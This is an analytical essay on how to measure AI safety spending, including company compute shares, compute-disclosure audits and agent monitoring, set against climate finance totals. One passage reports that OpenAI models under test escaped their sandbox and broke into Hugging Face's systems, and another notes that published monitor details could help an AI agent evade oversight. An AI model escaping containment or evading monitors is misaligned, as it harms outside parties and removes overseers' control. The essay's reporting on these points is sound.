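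The study also left out interpretability, one of the largest topics in safety research, because the field lacked well-established benchmarks. "Around half" therefore describes the benchmarks in the study and is weak evidence of the share of research or spending. People connected with the study created some of the benchmarks that came out well, including WMDP, but also ETHICS, which came out badly. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

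Their account of safetywashing suggests that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety when they apply for grants, which could inflate funding totals based on grant lists. They also think people tend to accept research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. McAleese's estimate for companies relied on the size of their safety teams, so it would count any capability work those teams did as safety work.

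### Definitions written to slow AI down

Two proposals from November 2026 define what counts as capability research rather than safety research. Both are intended to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. The definitions have to be strict because some companies might try to get around a limit by passing off capability research as safety research.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. Cutting compute for capability work must substantially slow AI progress, it must still do so when companies reframe their projects, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity. Calling everything an AI company does "capabilities" would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because they want companies to be able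 to use their remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information.

Their approach treats different kinds of work as follows:

| Kind of work | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Narrow safety activities | Not capabilities, though this exemption could go if it proves hard to apply |
| Narrow product development | Not capabilities, with the same condition |
| Work that might speed up AI progress | Better to call it capabilities wrongly than to exempt it wrongly |
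| Work that uses little compute | Its classification matters little |

Westover and Sheffield stress that they aren't trying to measure whether each activity actually improves capabilities, which they think is too uncertain to classify exactly. Their preference for false positives makes sense for a limit, since a company could exploit any gap in the definition. In an estimate of safety spending, the same preference lowers the total and so raises the ratio of climate or pandemic spending to AI safety spending.

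A count of safety spending has to include work that uses little compute, because a theorist may need almost no computing power but still draw a large salary. Subtracting capability compute from all compute also doesn't give an accurate figure for safety. The capability total excludes narrow product development, so an analyst who did this would count some ordinary product work as safety.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose an even stricter rule for the audited compute disclosures they want companies to publish. Any positive effect on capabilities makes compute "capabilities", even if the work also improves safety. The central cases are:

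- experiments to improve algorithms and data
- generating or filtering data
- training more capable AI systems
- a company's own use of its models for any of these

Under this rule, RLHF research that makes a model generally more useful is capability research, whatever the researchers intended. Applied literally, the rule would also exclude much other research. For instance, a tool that reveals why a model lied about its work could also help engineers fix the model's mistakes.

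Larsen and Dean word their categories somewhat more loosely than the rule. A company's internal use of its models counts as safety if it doesn't have *significant* side effects on capabilities. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use exempt compute in ways that greatly increase capabilities.

The line between safety and capability research matters more to someone who wants to know the size of the safety effort. In one hypothetical disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capability research and development and 4% to other research and development. Suppose a tenth of the capability work also had a substantial safety benefit. Counting that tenth would raise the safety research share from 4% to 10.4% of all compute, with no change in the research itself.

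IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes the narrower approach of identifying particular kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. Once research passes its threshold, policymakers would encourage companies to move resources into spreading the use of AI or making further automated research safer. Most dual-effect work wouldn't need to be classified, but this also means the approach can't provide a total for safety spending.

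### Excluding, including or splitting the money

Suppose AI companies spend $100 million on research. Of this, $20 million improves only safety, $30 million improves both safety and capability, and $50 million improves only capability. Work on another catastrophic risk receives $10 billion.

| Treatment of dual-effect work | AI safety spending | Comparison ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude it | $20 million | 500 |
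| Count half | $35 million | 286 |
| Include it | $50 million | 200 |

If S is spending on pure safety work and D is spending on dual-effect work, including dual-effect work multiplies the total by 1 + D/S, which is 2.5 in the example. The multiplier would be 10 if companies spent nine times as much on dual-effect work as on pure safety work, which is possible if most of what makes models reliable also helps to sell them.

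Excluding research that makes AI both safer and more capable is the best way to measure how much a company does for safety beyond what its business requires. This method is also the easiest to protect against relabelling, because a company can't raise its total by adding a safety aim to a commercial project. Including such research makes the total much easier to overstate, since the entire cost of training a model can be counted as safety spending on the basis of a small safety benefit.

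There is often no correct way to divide the cost of this research between safety and capabilities, even though splitting it looks like a fair compromise. Farmers have the same problem with sheep, which produce both wool and meat, because they can't say how much of the hay went into each.

The extra-cost rule described earlier doesn't fully solve this, because the result depends on which aim is counted first. Suppose a project costs $10 million, a purely commercial version would have cost $8 million, and a safety-only version would have cost $7 million. Counting the commercial aim first leaves $2 million for safety. Counting safety first assigns it $7 million and leaves $3 million for the commercial aim.

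Averaging $2 million and $7 million gives $4.5 million. Game theorists call this the Shapley value, which assigns each aim its extra cost, averaged over every order in which the aims could be added. It treats both aims equally and accounts for the full $10 million. However, companies would have to estimate honestly what two projects that nobody carried out would have cost. Readers would learn more from a published range of $2–7 million than from an unexplained 50%.

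A good argument against strictly excluding research that also improves capabilities is that doing so drops some of the most useful safety work. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* argues that past and present research has advanced both alignment and capability, contrary to the common view that the two are unrelated or in conflict. Companies have a reason to avoid safety methods that make their products worse, especially if their competitors avoid them, but methods that improve products can spread without a law or a donation, as RLHF did. A count that excludes these methods will tend to miss the safety research that companies are most willing to use.

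Research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check can make AI both safer and more capable. Ren and colleagues report the argument that people will need such methods to be sure that a very capable system isn't writing subtly malicious code. They also report the objection that developers will need the same methods to train more capable systems once ordinary human ratings are no longer good enough. Both claims can be true. Larsen and Dean's rule would classify this research as capabilities work if it helped even a little with training, even if the UK AI Security Institute or a private donor funded it entirely for safety.

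Ren and colleagues would answer that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. That is good advice about where to spend additional money, but a weaker reason to exclude existing work that improves both safety and capabilities from an estimate of how neglected AI safety is. Under the effect test, the estimate should include the part of RLHF that reduces catastrophic risk, even though companies would have paid for it anyway.

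To compare AI safety and climate spending consistently, an analyst who excludes RLHF because it helps sell chatbots must also exclude solar farms built mainly to sell electricity. This could reduce the climate total by hundreds of billions of dollars.

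## How much AI companies spend on safety

The best recent figure for safety spending inside an AI company comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety research used about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. Anthropic took the strict approach of excluding dual-effect work. OpenAI has instead published how much extra compute it needs to monitor its riskiest work. Neither figure converts directly into dollars.

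### Compute, staff and money

A company can measure its safety effort by the computing power used for safety work, the number of people who do that work, or the combined cost. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million each, and 200 of them work on safety. It also spends $4 billion on research compute, and its safety researchers get 6% of that.

| Resource | Total for research | For safety | Safety share |
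|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 people | 200 people | 20% |
| Compute | $4 billion | $240 million | 6% |
| Money for both | $5 billion | $440 million | 8.8% |

The company could truthfully report any of these percentages. If safety researchers earn the same as their colleagues, the share of money is a weighted average of the other two:

money share = k × staff share + (1 − k) × compute share

Here k is the fraction of the research budget spent on staff, 0.2 in the example. As compute takes up more of the budget, k falls and the money share gets closer to the compute share.

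McAleese and other outsiders relied on staff numbers because they had little other data, but headcount is becoming a worse measure of how much work gets done. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. When safety researchers hand work to AI agents, some of the cost moves from salaries to compute, and their team may get much more done without hiring anyone.

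More compute doesn't increase research output in proportion, because researchers also need time to think of ideas worth testing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling compute alone increases progress by about 37%, and doubling labour alone, counting work by both people and AI, increases it by about 46%.

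Safety research may need a different mix. Suppose its exponents were 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute. In a model of this form, a team gets the most from its budget by dividing the money in proportion to the exponents, so safety teams would spend 20% of their money on compute and other teams 45%. If safety got 10% of the whole research budget, its share of compute would be

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.45) ≈ 4.7%

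and its share of spending on labour would be about 14%. The exponents for safety are invented, but they show how a company could have a low compute share without starving its safety teams of compute.

### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. A few days later the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying that compute is among the easiest research inputs to verify, and so could be important in enforcing a slowdown.

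Anthropic's 6% compute estimate covers 13 to 20 July. IT之家 reports that the company called the figure conservative because it excludes dual-effect work and safety classifiers, which are programs that check for dangerous requests or answers and use a separate pool of compute. Anthropic also warned that the percentage doesn't measure its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model.

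Counting even part of the dual-effect work could raise the share considerably. Classifiers may run on compute that isn't included in the research total. If so, anyone who adds their cost to the safety figure should also add it to the total, or the share will be too high.

A single week is also a short period to measure. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute out of 100. If the company starts a training run that uses another 50 units, the safety share falls to 4%, even though safety research still uses 6 units. Anthropic expected its figures to change if companies agreed to slow down together.

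#### What the 12% means

Anthropic published a second compute figure, 12%, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. IT之家 describes it as the share of compute for AI-driven research and development that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all AI research and development compute that went to AI-driven work of any kind.

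EconoTimes' version is more plausible because it gives a current figure for each policy that it says Anthropic discussed. The policies were reserving compute for safety, which now gets 6%, and limiting the share available to AI research agents, which now get 12%. On IT之家's version, Anthropic would have given no current figure for the agents' share.

Safety's share of all research compute is about 6% whether EconoTimes or IT之家 is right. If EconoTimes is right, the 12% is not a safety share, and adding it to the 6% would be a mistake because agents may do some of the safety research. If IT之家 is right, AI-driven work used at most half of the research compute, since 12% of half is already the full 6%.

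### From a share to an amount

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public gives a rough idea of the money involved. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). In all of 2025, it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure (Kanchwala, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*).

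These are not research totals, because Anthropic also needs compute to serve its customers. If research and development accounted for a fraction r of the expense, and safety had the same 6% share as in the July week, then

safety compute = $8.945 billion × r × 0.06

for the half-year.

| Research share of the expense (r) | Safety compute in six months | At a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $134 million | $268 million |
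| 50% | $268 million | $537 million |
| 75% | $403 million | $805 million |

The lowest yearly figure for Anthropic is about five times the top of McAleese's range for the safety teams of all the AI companies he counted in 2023. The lowest and highest figures are about 20% and 59% of the corrected philanthropic total for 2026, $1.36 billion. Salaries would add to these figures. A narrow count that leaves out companies therefore probably misses hundreds of millions of dollars a year at Anthropic alone.

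In early 2026, the annual rate of spending on compute and infrastructure was about 2.4 times the 2025 total. If safety's share of that spending had stayed constant, spending on safety compute would also have grown 2.4-fold without any change in the company's priorities. Judging those priorities therefore requires knowing the share spent on safety, but estimating how neglected AI safety is requires the amount.

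A company's total spending on compute and infrastructure doesn't show how much went to safety. American accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development costs, but not to break them down by aim. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does describe a safety aim for the company as a whole. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. If an analyst applied the primary-purpose test to that statement, all of Anthropic's spending might count as AI safety, including the cost of answering customers' everyday questions, so the test makes sense only for particular activities.

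Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026) assesses the company's progress towards five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law. No chapter is devoted to spending. The foreword cites results, such as more than 33,000 serious software flaws that defenders found with Claude. These results are useful for the effect test, but they don't show what the work cost or how much of it Anthropic paid for.

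Companies may also describe their safety costs differently to different audiences. Investors might see a large safety budget as money that could have been profit, while regulators might see it as a reason to trust the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the share filing that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety in order to sound like a normal company.

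### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a much larger share. It said it would devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured so far to aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike led the team it created for this work.

Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

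Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, safety would not have received 20% of its compute in later years, because the pledge covered only the compute the company had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later. The wording also allowed OpenAI to spread the 20% over the four years, which would have made each year's share even smaller.

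The episode weakens Anthropic's argument that safety's share of compute understates the amount of safety work. Safety research may need less compute than training, but researchers who expect to be refused compute will also choose projects that need little of it. A low share can therefore result from research that needs little compute, from rationing of compute, or from both.

### Monitoring as safety spending

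OpenAI's newer figure is also about 20%, but it measures the compute that safety monitoring adds. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for offensive hacking skills escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and began using a new monitoring system for the riskiest work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

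The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. If that work makes up a fraction q of the company's compute before monitoring, the monitoring's share of all compute is

0.2q / (1 + 0.2q)

This comes to 16.7% if the monitoring system covers everything, 4.8% if it covers a quarter, and 2% if it covers a tenth. OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% don't show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety, because the first figure is for monitors, the second is for research, and they are percentages of different totals.

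There is a good case for counting the monitoring as safety spending, because OpenAI introduced it in response to a safety failure and the results of a dangerous-capability test. Work that would have cost $100 million now costs $120 million, and under the extra-cost rule the added $20 million, a sixth of the new cost, counts as safety. OpenAI said it wouldn't bill customers for the overhead, which suggests it isn't selling monitoring as a product feature, although it could still recover the cost through its general prices.

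The argument against counting OpenAI's monitoring as safety spending is that OpenAI's own work creates the danger. A chemical plant that doubles its stock of poison will need more alarms, but the larger safety budget doesn't mean the town is safer. If OpenAI doubled its risky training, its monitoring costs would roughly double too, and the total risk could still rise. The company also has commercial reasons to stop its models from breaking into other companies' systems.

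Anthropic's figures show how closely the cost of monitoring AI agents follows the amount of work they do. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026. A system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Another system reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends around 50 of the most urgent to human reviewers. Nearly all the automated checking is therefore of actions that turn out to be harmless, and a company with twice as many agents would need about twice as much checking.

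Monitoring is a routine safeguard, so a total for all protection against AI risk should include it, but separately from safety research, which can help every developer. A working monitor at OpenAI mainly offsets danger from OpenAI's own models, so an analyst should count it as progress on a neglected problem only if they also consider how much danger the monitored work adds.

OpenAI's pause is even harder to count. The company still paid its staff and could use its chips for smaller training runs and tests of its safeguards. It mainly lost time, which would not appear as safety spending in a measure of compute, staff or money.

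### Verified disclosures

Outsiders can't check most of these figures. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They would monitor metrics such as its compute allocation. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that all the leading companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland's main aim is to make a slowdown enforceable, but the same reports would give a much better estimate of safety spending.

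Larsen and Dean, whose strict rule for dual-effect work forms part of the same proposal, describe the process in more detail:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips in a database, with the number of chip-hours and, depending on the type of job, details such as the user, the model, the data and whether the results feed into training.
2. **Classification.** It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, because an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capability research and other uses, and estimate how much compute was idle.
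3. **Publication.** The company reports the share of compute that went to each use.
4. **Audit.** Outsiders check that the compute they can see went where the company claims, and that the company has no other compute hidden from them.

The last check matters because hidden chips can distort a share even if every visible job is in the right category. Suppose a company reports 4 units of safety research and 64 of capability research, but runs another 20 units of capability research on chips the auditors don't know about. The reported safety share of research would be 5.9%, but the true share would be 4.5%.

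#### Three safety shares from one disclosure

Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with an invented company. They also show how the company might divide its compute after moving most of its capability research budget to other uses.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
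| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to 98% and 99%. The missing part is probably customer use that the company then trains on, because Larsen and Dean elsewhere put capability work at 66% and 20%, and those figures would bring both columns to 100%.

If the other research and development stands in for safety research, there are at least three ways to state the company's original safety share:

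- **4%** of all compute
- 4 / (4 + 64) = **5.9%** of research compute
- (4 + 4) / (4 + 4 + 64) = **11.1%** of research and classifier compute

The second figure is the closest equivalent to Anthropic's 6%, since both are shares of research compute and exclude classifiers. The third is almost twice as large, although the company does no more safety work.

After the change, the company uses 2.75 times as much compute for non-capability research, but the share of research compute used this way rises sixfold, from 5.9% to 11 / (11 + 19) ≈ 36.7%. More than half of that increase, measured as a multiple, comes from cutting capability research, which might reduce risk but adds no safety work.

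Non-capability research also only approximates safety research. It could include a study of how office workers use chatbots, which would make the safety figure too high, and it excludes dual-effect safety research, which would make the figure too low. These errors could partly cancel, but readers couldn't tell from the disclosure whether they had.

#### How accurate an audit would need to be

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method would work against a company determined to cheat during a slowdown. They believe auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. If this means 6% of all compute, auditors could check that capability research hadn't grown from 20% to 64%. But they couldn't tell whether the company did any safety research, because the error would be larger than the 4% that goes to all other research in the example.

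Auditors may learn more than they can publish. METR, an outside evaluator, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers about redactions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. A single safety percentage would reveal less than that evidence, but a list of projects might reveal too much, and readers would need such a list to recalculate the total under another definition.

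Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but not essential, because auditors could enforce a limit on compute without it. That is reasonable if the goal is a slowdown, but a verified figure that stays confidential is no help in estimating world spending on AI safety.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to reserve a minimum share of compute for safety and to publish all the code and results from that share, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check that companies had published the work, without having to decide whether each project was really about safety. A company would have little reason to use this compute for valuable capability research, since its competitors would get the results too, and outsiders could easily spot serious violations.

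The approach works less well for safety research that is dangerous to publish. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain instructions for building one, and a detailed account of a monitoring system may help an AI agent or a thief evade it. Companies could use the exceptions to hide capability research if all such work were covered. But if none of it were, they would have to do some of their most important safety research outside the reserved share, and a count based on that share would leave it out.

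## What counts as climate spending

The best-known figure for climate spending is about $2 trillion a year. Most of this money buys solar farms, electric cars, efficient buildings and other things that people would need in some form even if the climate were stable. The narrowest count in the table covers only American government programmes that are mainly about climate change, and comes to less than $1 billion.

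| What it counts | Year | Amount | Closest kind of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate finance worldwide | 2024 | $2,008 billion | Buying AI products that are safer than the alternative, at full price |
| The public part of that total | 2024 | about $750 billion | State investment in such products, plus government institutes |
| Rich countries' reported finance for poorer ones | 2024 | $136.7 billion | Free or cheap computing power, at list price |
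| The same finance, counting only what donors give up | 2024 | $32.5–44.5 billion | What that computing power costs the giver |
| Philanthropy | 2023 | $9–15 billion | Grants from AI safety funders |
| US government climate science | 2017 | $2.8 billion | Testing AI systems and forecasting their progress |
| US programmes mainly about climate change | 2017 | $632 million | Public programmes that pass the primary-purpose test |

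### The $2 trillion total

In *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, Abraham, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) counted $2,008 billion of climate finance for 2024 and gave a preliminary estimate of $2,060 billion for 2025. Their organisation, Climate Policy Initiative, has published such totals since 2011. In 2024 energy systems, mostly renewable power, received $954 billion, transport $497 billion, and buildings and infrastructure $364 billion. Spending purely on adaptation was only $64 billion.

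Climate Policy Initiative defines climate finance by its aims, but in practice mostly works from a list of technologies, as environmental statisticians do. The list in its *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025) includes renewable power and fully electric cars, but excludes plug-in hybrids, nuclear power and nearly all carbon capture. The organisation counts loans in full, even though borrowers must repay them.

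The total counts efficient buildings and electric cars differently. For buildings, it includes only the extra cost of new equipment that saves energy, or the full cost of a refurbishment. For electric cars, it includes the whole price. If an electric car costs $35,000 and a similar petrol car costs $30,000, the total rises by $35,000, although only $5,000 of that is extra cost. Battery electric vehicles made up nearly 80% of transport finance in 2024, or roughly $400 billion. If a seventh of that was extra cost, as in this example, counting only the extra cost would remove about $340 billion from the world total.

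The International Energy Agency counts only the extra cost of efficient vehicles and puts 2024 transport spending at $312 billion, compared with Climate Policy Initiative's $492 billion for a somewhat different set of projects. But the agency also includes $388 billion for electricity grids, while Climate Policy Initiative includes $1 billion because it is hard to tell which grid projects help renewable power. Even so, the agency's total without fossil fuels is $2,031 billion, only about 1% higher than Climate Policy Initiative's. *Global landscape of energy transition finance 2025* (2025), by Climate Policy Initiative and the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives a third figure of $2.4 trillion for investment in the energy transition.

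#### Ordinary business

Commercial banks and other commercial lenders provided $572 billion of the 2024 total and corporations provided $327 billion, so investors looking for a profit provided about 45% of the money. Households provided $333 billion. State-owned companies and financial institutions, which often operate commercially, provided $329 billion. These four groups together provided 78% of the total.

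That 78% is a rough upper limit on the share that people would have spent for ordinary reasons, because climate policy makes many of these investments profitable. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to policies including carbon prices, building standards, tax incentives and Chinese state-directed credit. Without these policies, some investors would have built gas plants or nothing. But solar power costs about 90% less than in 2010, and most new large renewable projects are now cheaper than new fossil fuel plants. Large solar farms and onshore wind farms received 27% of climate finance in 2024, about $540 billion. Where they are the cheapest source of power, the extra-cost rule would give spending there a weight of zero.

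Climate Policy Initiative leaves out the subsidies that are most clearly climate spending, such as feed-in tariffs, which guarantee wind farms a high price for their electricity. It excludes these payments to avoid double counting, because they reimburse investments already in its total. But counting the subsidy instead of the wind farm would better measure how much people sacrifice for the climate.

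AI companies add to total climate spending. Large technology companies signed 43% of the agreements to buy clean power in 2024, as data centres' demand for electricity grew.

India has told the UN climate body that Climate Policy Initiative's method tracks investment across the market rather than climate finance. That seems right, and the method is useful for some purposes, such as checking whether the world is building enough clean power, which requires counting every wind farm, including the profitable ones. But private investors follow returns and have little reason to care about adaptation, as Policy Center for the New South's *The New Architects of Climate Action* (2026) argues.

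### Public money

Public institutions provided about $750 billion of the 2024 total. Only $140 billion came from government budgets. Most of the rest came from development banks and from state-owned companies and lenders, and China accounted for 72% of the money from state-owned companies and lenders. The public total is therefore a poor match for the budgets of the UK AI Security Institute and the US National Science Foundation, which do not buy power stations as some of these public investors do.

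Even a government's own climate budget mostly pays for things with other purposes. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined climate totals compiled by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in *Climate Change* (2018). For the 2017 fiscal year, the budget office reported $13.2 billion in proposed climate funding: $9.0 billion for clean energy technology, $2.8 billion for climate science and $1.4 billion for international assistance.

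The auditors looked at six departments and agencies that together accounted for $11.4 billion of the total. They searched the agencies' budget documents for terms such as "climate change", "renewable energy" and "adaptation", then read how each agency described its programmes. They classified a programme as primary-purpose if climate change was its main focus, and as multiple-purpose if the agency also gave other goals.

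Only 18 of the 533 programmes were mainly about climate change. Their combined funding for 2017 was $632 million, about 6% of the six agencies' reported climate money. The other 515 included:

- 331 clean energy programmes, which also aimed to lower energy costs, reduce dependence on foreign fuel, develop the economy or clean the air
- 137 science programmes, which also served purposes such as weather forecasting
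- 47 programmes for adaptation, international assistance or a mixture of activities

All the primary-purpose money for 2017 went to climate science, because the one clean energy programme among the 18 programmes no longer had a budget of its own. Thirteen of the 18 mainly collected data, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air or the thickness of polar ice. Because these programmes help people understand the danger but don't reduce it directly, they are more like tests of what AI models can do, or research on how fast AI is improving, than like alignment research.

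Under the primary-purpose test, the Department of Energy's programmes count for little because a 1977 law created the department to deal with energy shortages, among other things, even though cheaper solar power reduces emissions. GAO chose the agencies partly for their size, and it warned that the results don't apply to the rest of the government.

The budget office's staff generally agreed with these findings but rejected GAO's recommendations. GAO wanted future climate reports to include programmes that climate change will make more expensive, such as disaster relief and flood insurance. The staff replied that nobody had a test for identifying those programmes, so the choice would be subjective. They also said it was hard to separate spending on adaptation from routine decisions. For example, an agency might build a sea wall higher because the sea is rising, without recording the extra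 cost as climate spending.

GAO's recommendation makes sense for planning a budget, but its list would be a bad measure of prevention. The government estimated that severe weather and fire had cost it $357 billion over about ten years. That averages about $36 billion a year, nearly three times the reported annual climate budget. Repairing storm damage doesn't make the next storm less likely, so counting it as climate spending would be like counting a company's losses from an AI-assisted cyberattack as AI safety spending.

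### Finance for poorer countries

In 2009 rich countries promised to provide or mobilise $100 billion a year for climate action in poorer countries by 2020. By their own figures, they missed the goal in 2020 and 2021, then reached $115.9 billion in 2022, $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024. *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026), written for the charity Oxfam, recalculates the figures for 2023 and 2024. It estimates that this finance cost rich countries only $32.5–44.5 billion in 2024, at most about a third of the reported amount.

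Kowalzig and colleagues apply two discounts. The first adjusts for climate relevance using Rio markers, the grades that donors give projects for their climate aims. The low estimate counts a project with a significant climate objective at 30% and one with a principal climate objective at 85%, the lowest percentages any donor uses. The high estimate counts most projects with a significant objective at up to 50% and those with a principal objective at up to 100%. Development banks mostly report amounts instead of Rio markers, and the researchers accepted those amounts without a discount.

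The second discount applies to loans. They count only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift:

grant element = 1 − (present value of expected repayments / amount of the loan)

Present value means what future payments are worth today. Suppose a government lends $100 million at 2% interest and gets the whole loan back after ten years. If its own borrowing cost, plus a margin for the risk of not being repaid, is 5%, the repayments are worth about $77 million today, so the grant element is 23%. If the project has a significant climate objective, the low estimate counts

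$100 million × 0.30 × 0.23 ≈ $7 million

and the high estimate about $12 million. A donor that counts significant projects in full could report all $100 million.

The grant element depends heavily on the discount rate. At 7%, which the OECD's method uses for lower-middle-income countries, the grant element of the same loan would be 35%. Kowalzig and colleagues calculated that Japan's cheap climate loans in 2024 had an average grant element of 42% at market-based rates, compared with 70% by the OECD's method. Loans from the World Bank's main lending arm had an average grant element of about −5%, so the bank could expect a small profit after borrowing costs and the risk of default.

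Loans account for most of the difference between the reported and recalculated totals. In 2024, the recalculated total was at most 64% of the reported total for money that governments provided directly, but at most 22% for money from development banks, which provide more loans and fewer grants.

Interest rates also affect how the estimates change over time. Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report* put the true value for 2022 at $28–35 billion. The 2024 range is higher partly because Oxfam no longer assumes that loans on near-market terms contain no gift. Governments now pay more to borrow, so a loan at the same interest rate costs them more to provide.

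The choice between $136.7 billion and $32.5–44.5 billion depends on the purpose. Oxfam wants to measure what rich countries sacrifice, so it gives no credit for guarantees, shares in companies or private investment that public money attracted. But a loan that costs the lender nothing can pay for a solar farm that nobody else would finance, so the reported total may be closer to the truth for the effect test. Oxfam campaigns for more climate finance and benefits from a low figure, but it published its percentages and interest rates, so others can repeat the calculation.

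An Oxfam-style count would also shrink Anthropic's credits for Project Glasswing and NVIDIA's offer of computing time to what the companies gave up.

Climate aid may soon shrink under either method. *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026), from the American environmental group NRDC, reports that total development aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest one-year drop on record, though many countries have tried to protect the climate part.

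### Misapplied Rio markers

Donors can exaggerate a project's climate value by giving it too high a grade or by counting too large a percentage of its cost. Kowalzig and colleagues call both practices well documented. They cite a study by the charity CARE and one by Borst, Wencker and Niekler, who used automated text classification to estimate how much donors over-report aid for adaptation.

Many of the doubtful cases involve projects with several plausible aims. In a later review of American aid, GAO described a project in Guatemala that helped farmers switch to more profitable crops. Because the crops could also survive drought, the US aid agency counted some of the money as adaptation spending. That may be reasonable, but it is hard to say how much of a project that raises farmers' incomes should count as climate spending. Mistakes can also lower the total, because some American aid missions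 with such projects did not report this indirect support.

Donors also differ in how much of a significant project they count, from 30% to 100%. Because of this spread, Kowalzig and colleagues suspect that the higher figures are too generous. They admit that the lower figures could instead be too cautious, but think this unlikely because governments are under pressure to report large amounts.

Donors can fairly say that they followed the agreed reporting rules. Kowalzig and colleagues accept that the official totals aren't errors and that countries had no agreed definition of what should count towards the $100 billion. But they say rich countries strongly resisted having to report the grant element of their loans, which would have let readers see the difference. Members of the International Development Finance Club, a group of development banks, have adopted more conservative methods, which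 reduced their share of adaptation finance in Climate Policy Initiative's 2025 count.

### Research, philanthropy and extreme warming

Research is the type of climate spending most similar to most AI safety spending, but the $2 trillion total leaves out the cost of developing new technologies. GAO's figure of $2.8 billion for American climate science is a better starting point, though it covers only one country and dates from almost ten years ago. Some of the $9.0 billion for clean energy also paid for research, the climate counterpart of dual-effect work on AI.

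Philanthropy is easier to compare, because donors to both causes give without expecting a profit. Abraham and colleagues don't report it separately, but include foundations in a $24 billion "other" category with pension funds, export credit agencies and unidentified sources. Coefficient Giving's estimate of $9–15 billion for 2023 is more useful, and the funder bulletin is its natural counterpart for AI. Their aims still differ, because many climate donors want to limit ordinary warming, while many AI safety donors are mainly worried about a global catastrophe.

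A narrow count for climate would include only work aimed at catastrophic warming, such as research on whether ice sheets could collapse or whether temperatures could rise much faster than expected. Neither Climate Policy Initiative nor the American budget office has a category for this. Two of GAO's 18 programmes give a rough idea of scale. A satellite that measures polar ice had a proposed budget of $112 million for 2017, and the Department of Energy's climate modelling had $104 million. The total of $216 million overstates what these two programmes spend on catastrophic warming, because they also study ordinary warming, but it leaves out spending in the rest of the world.

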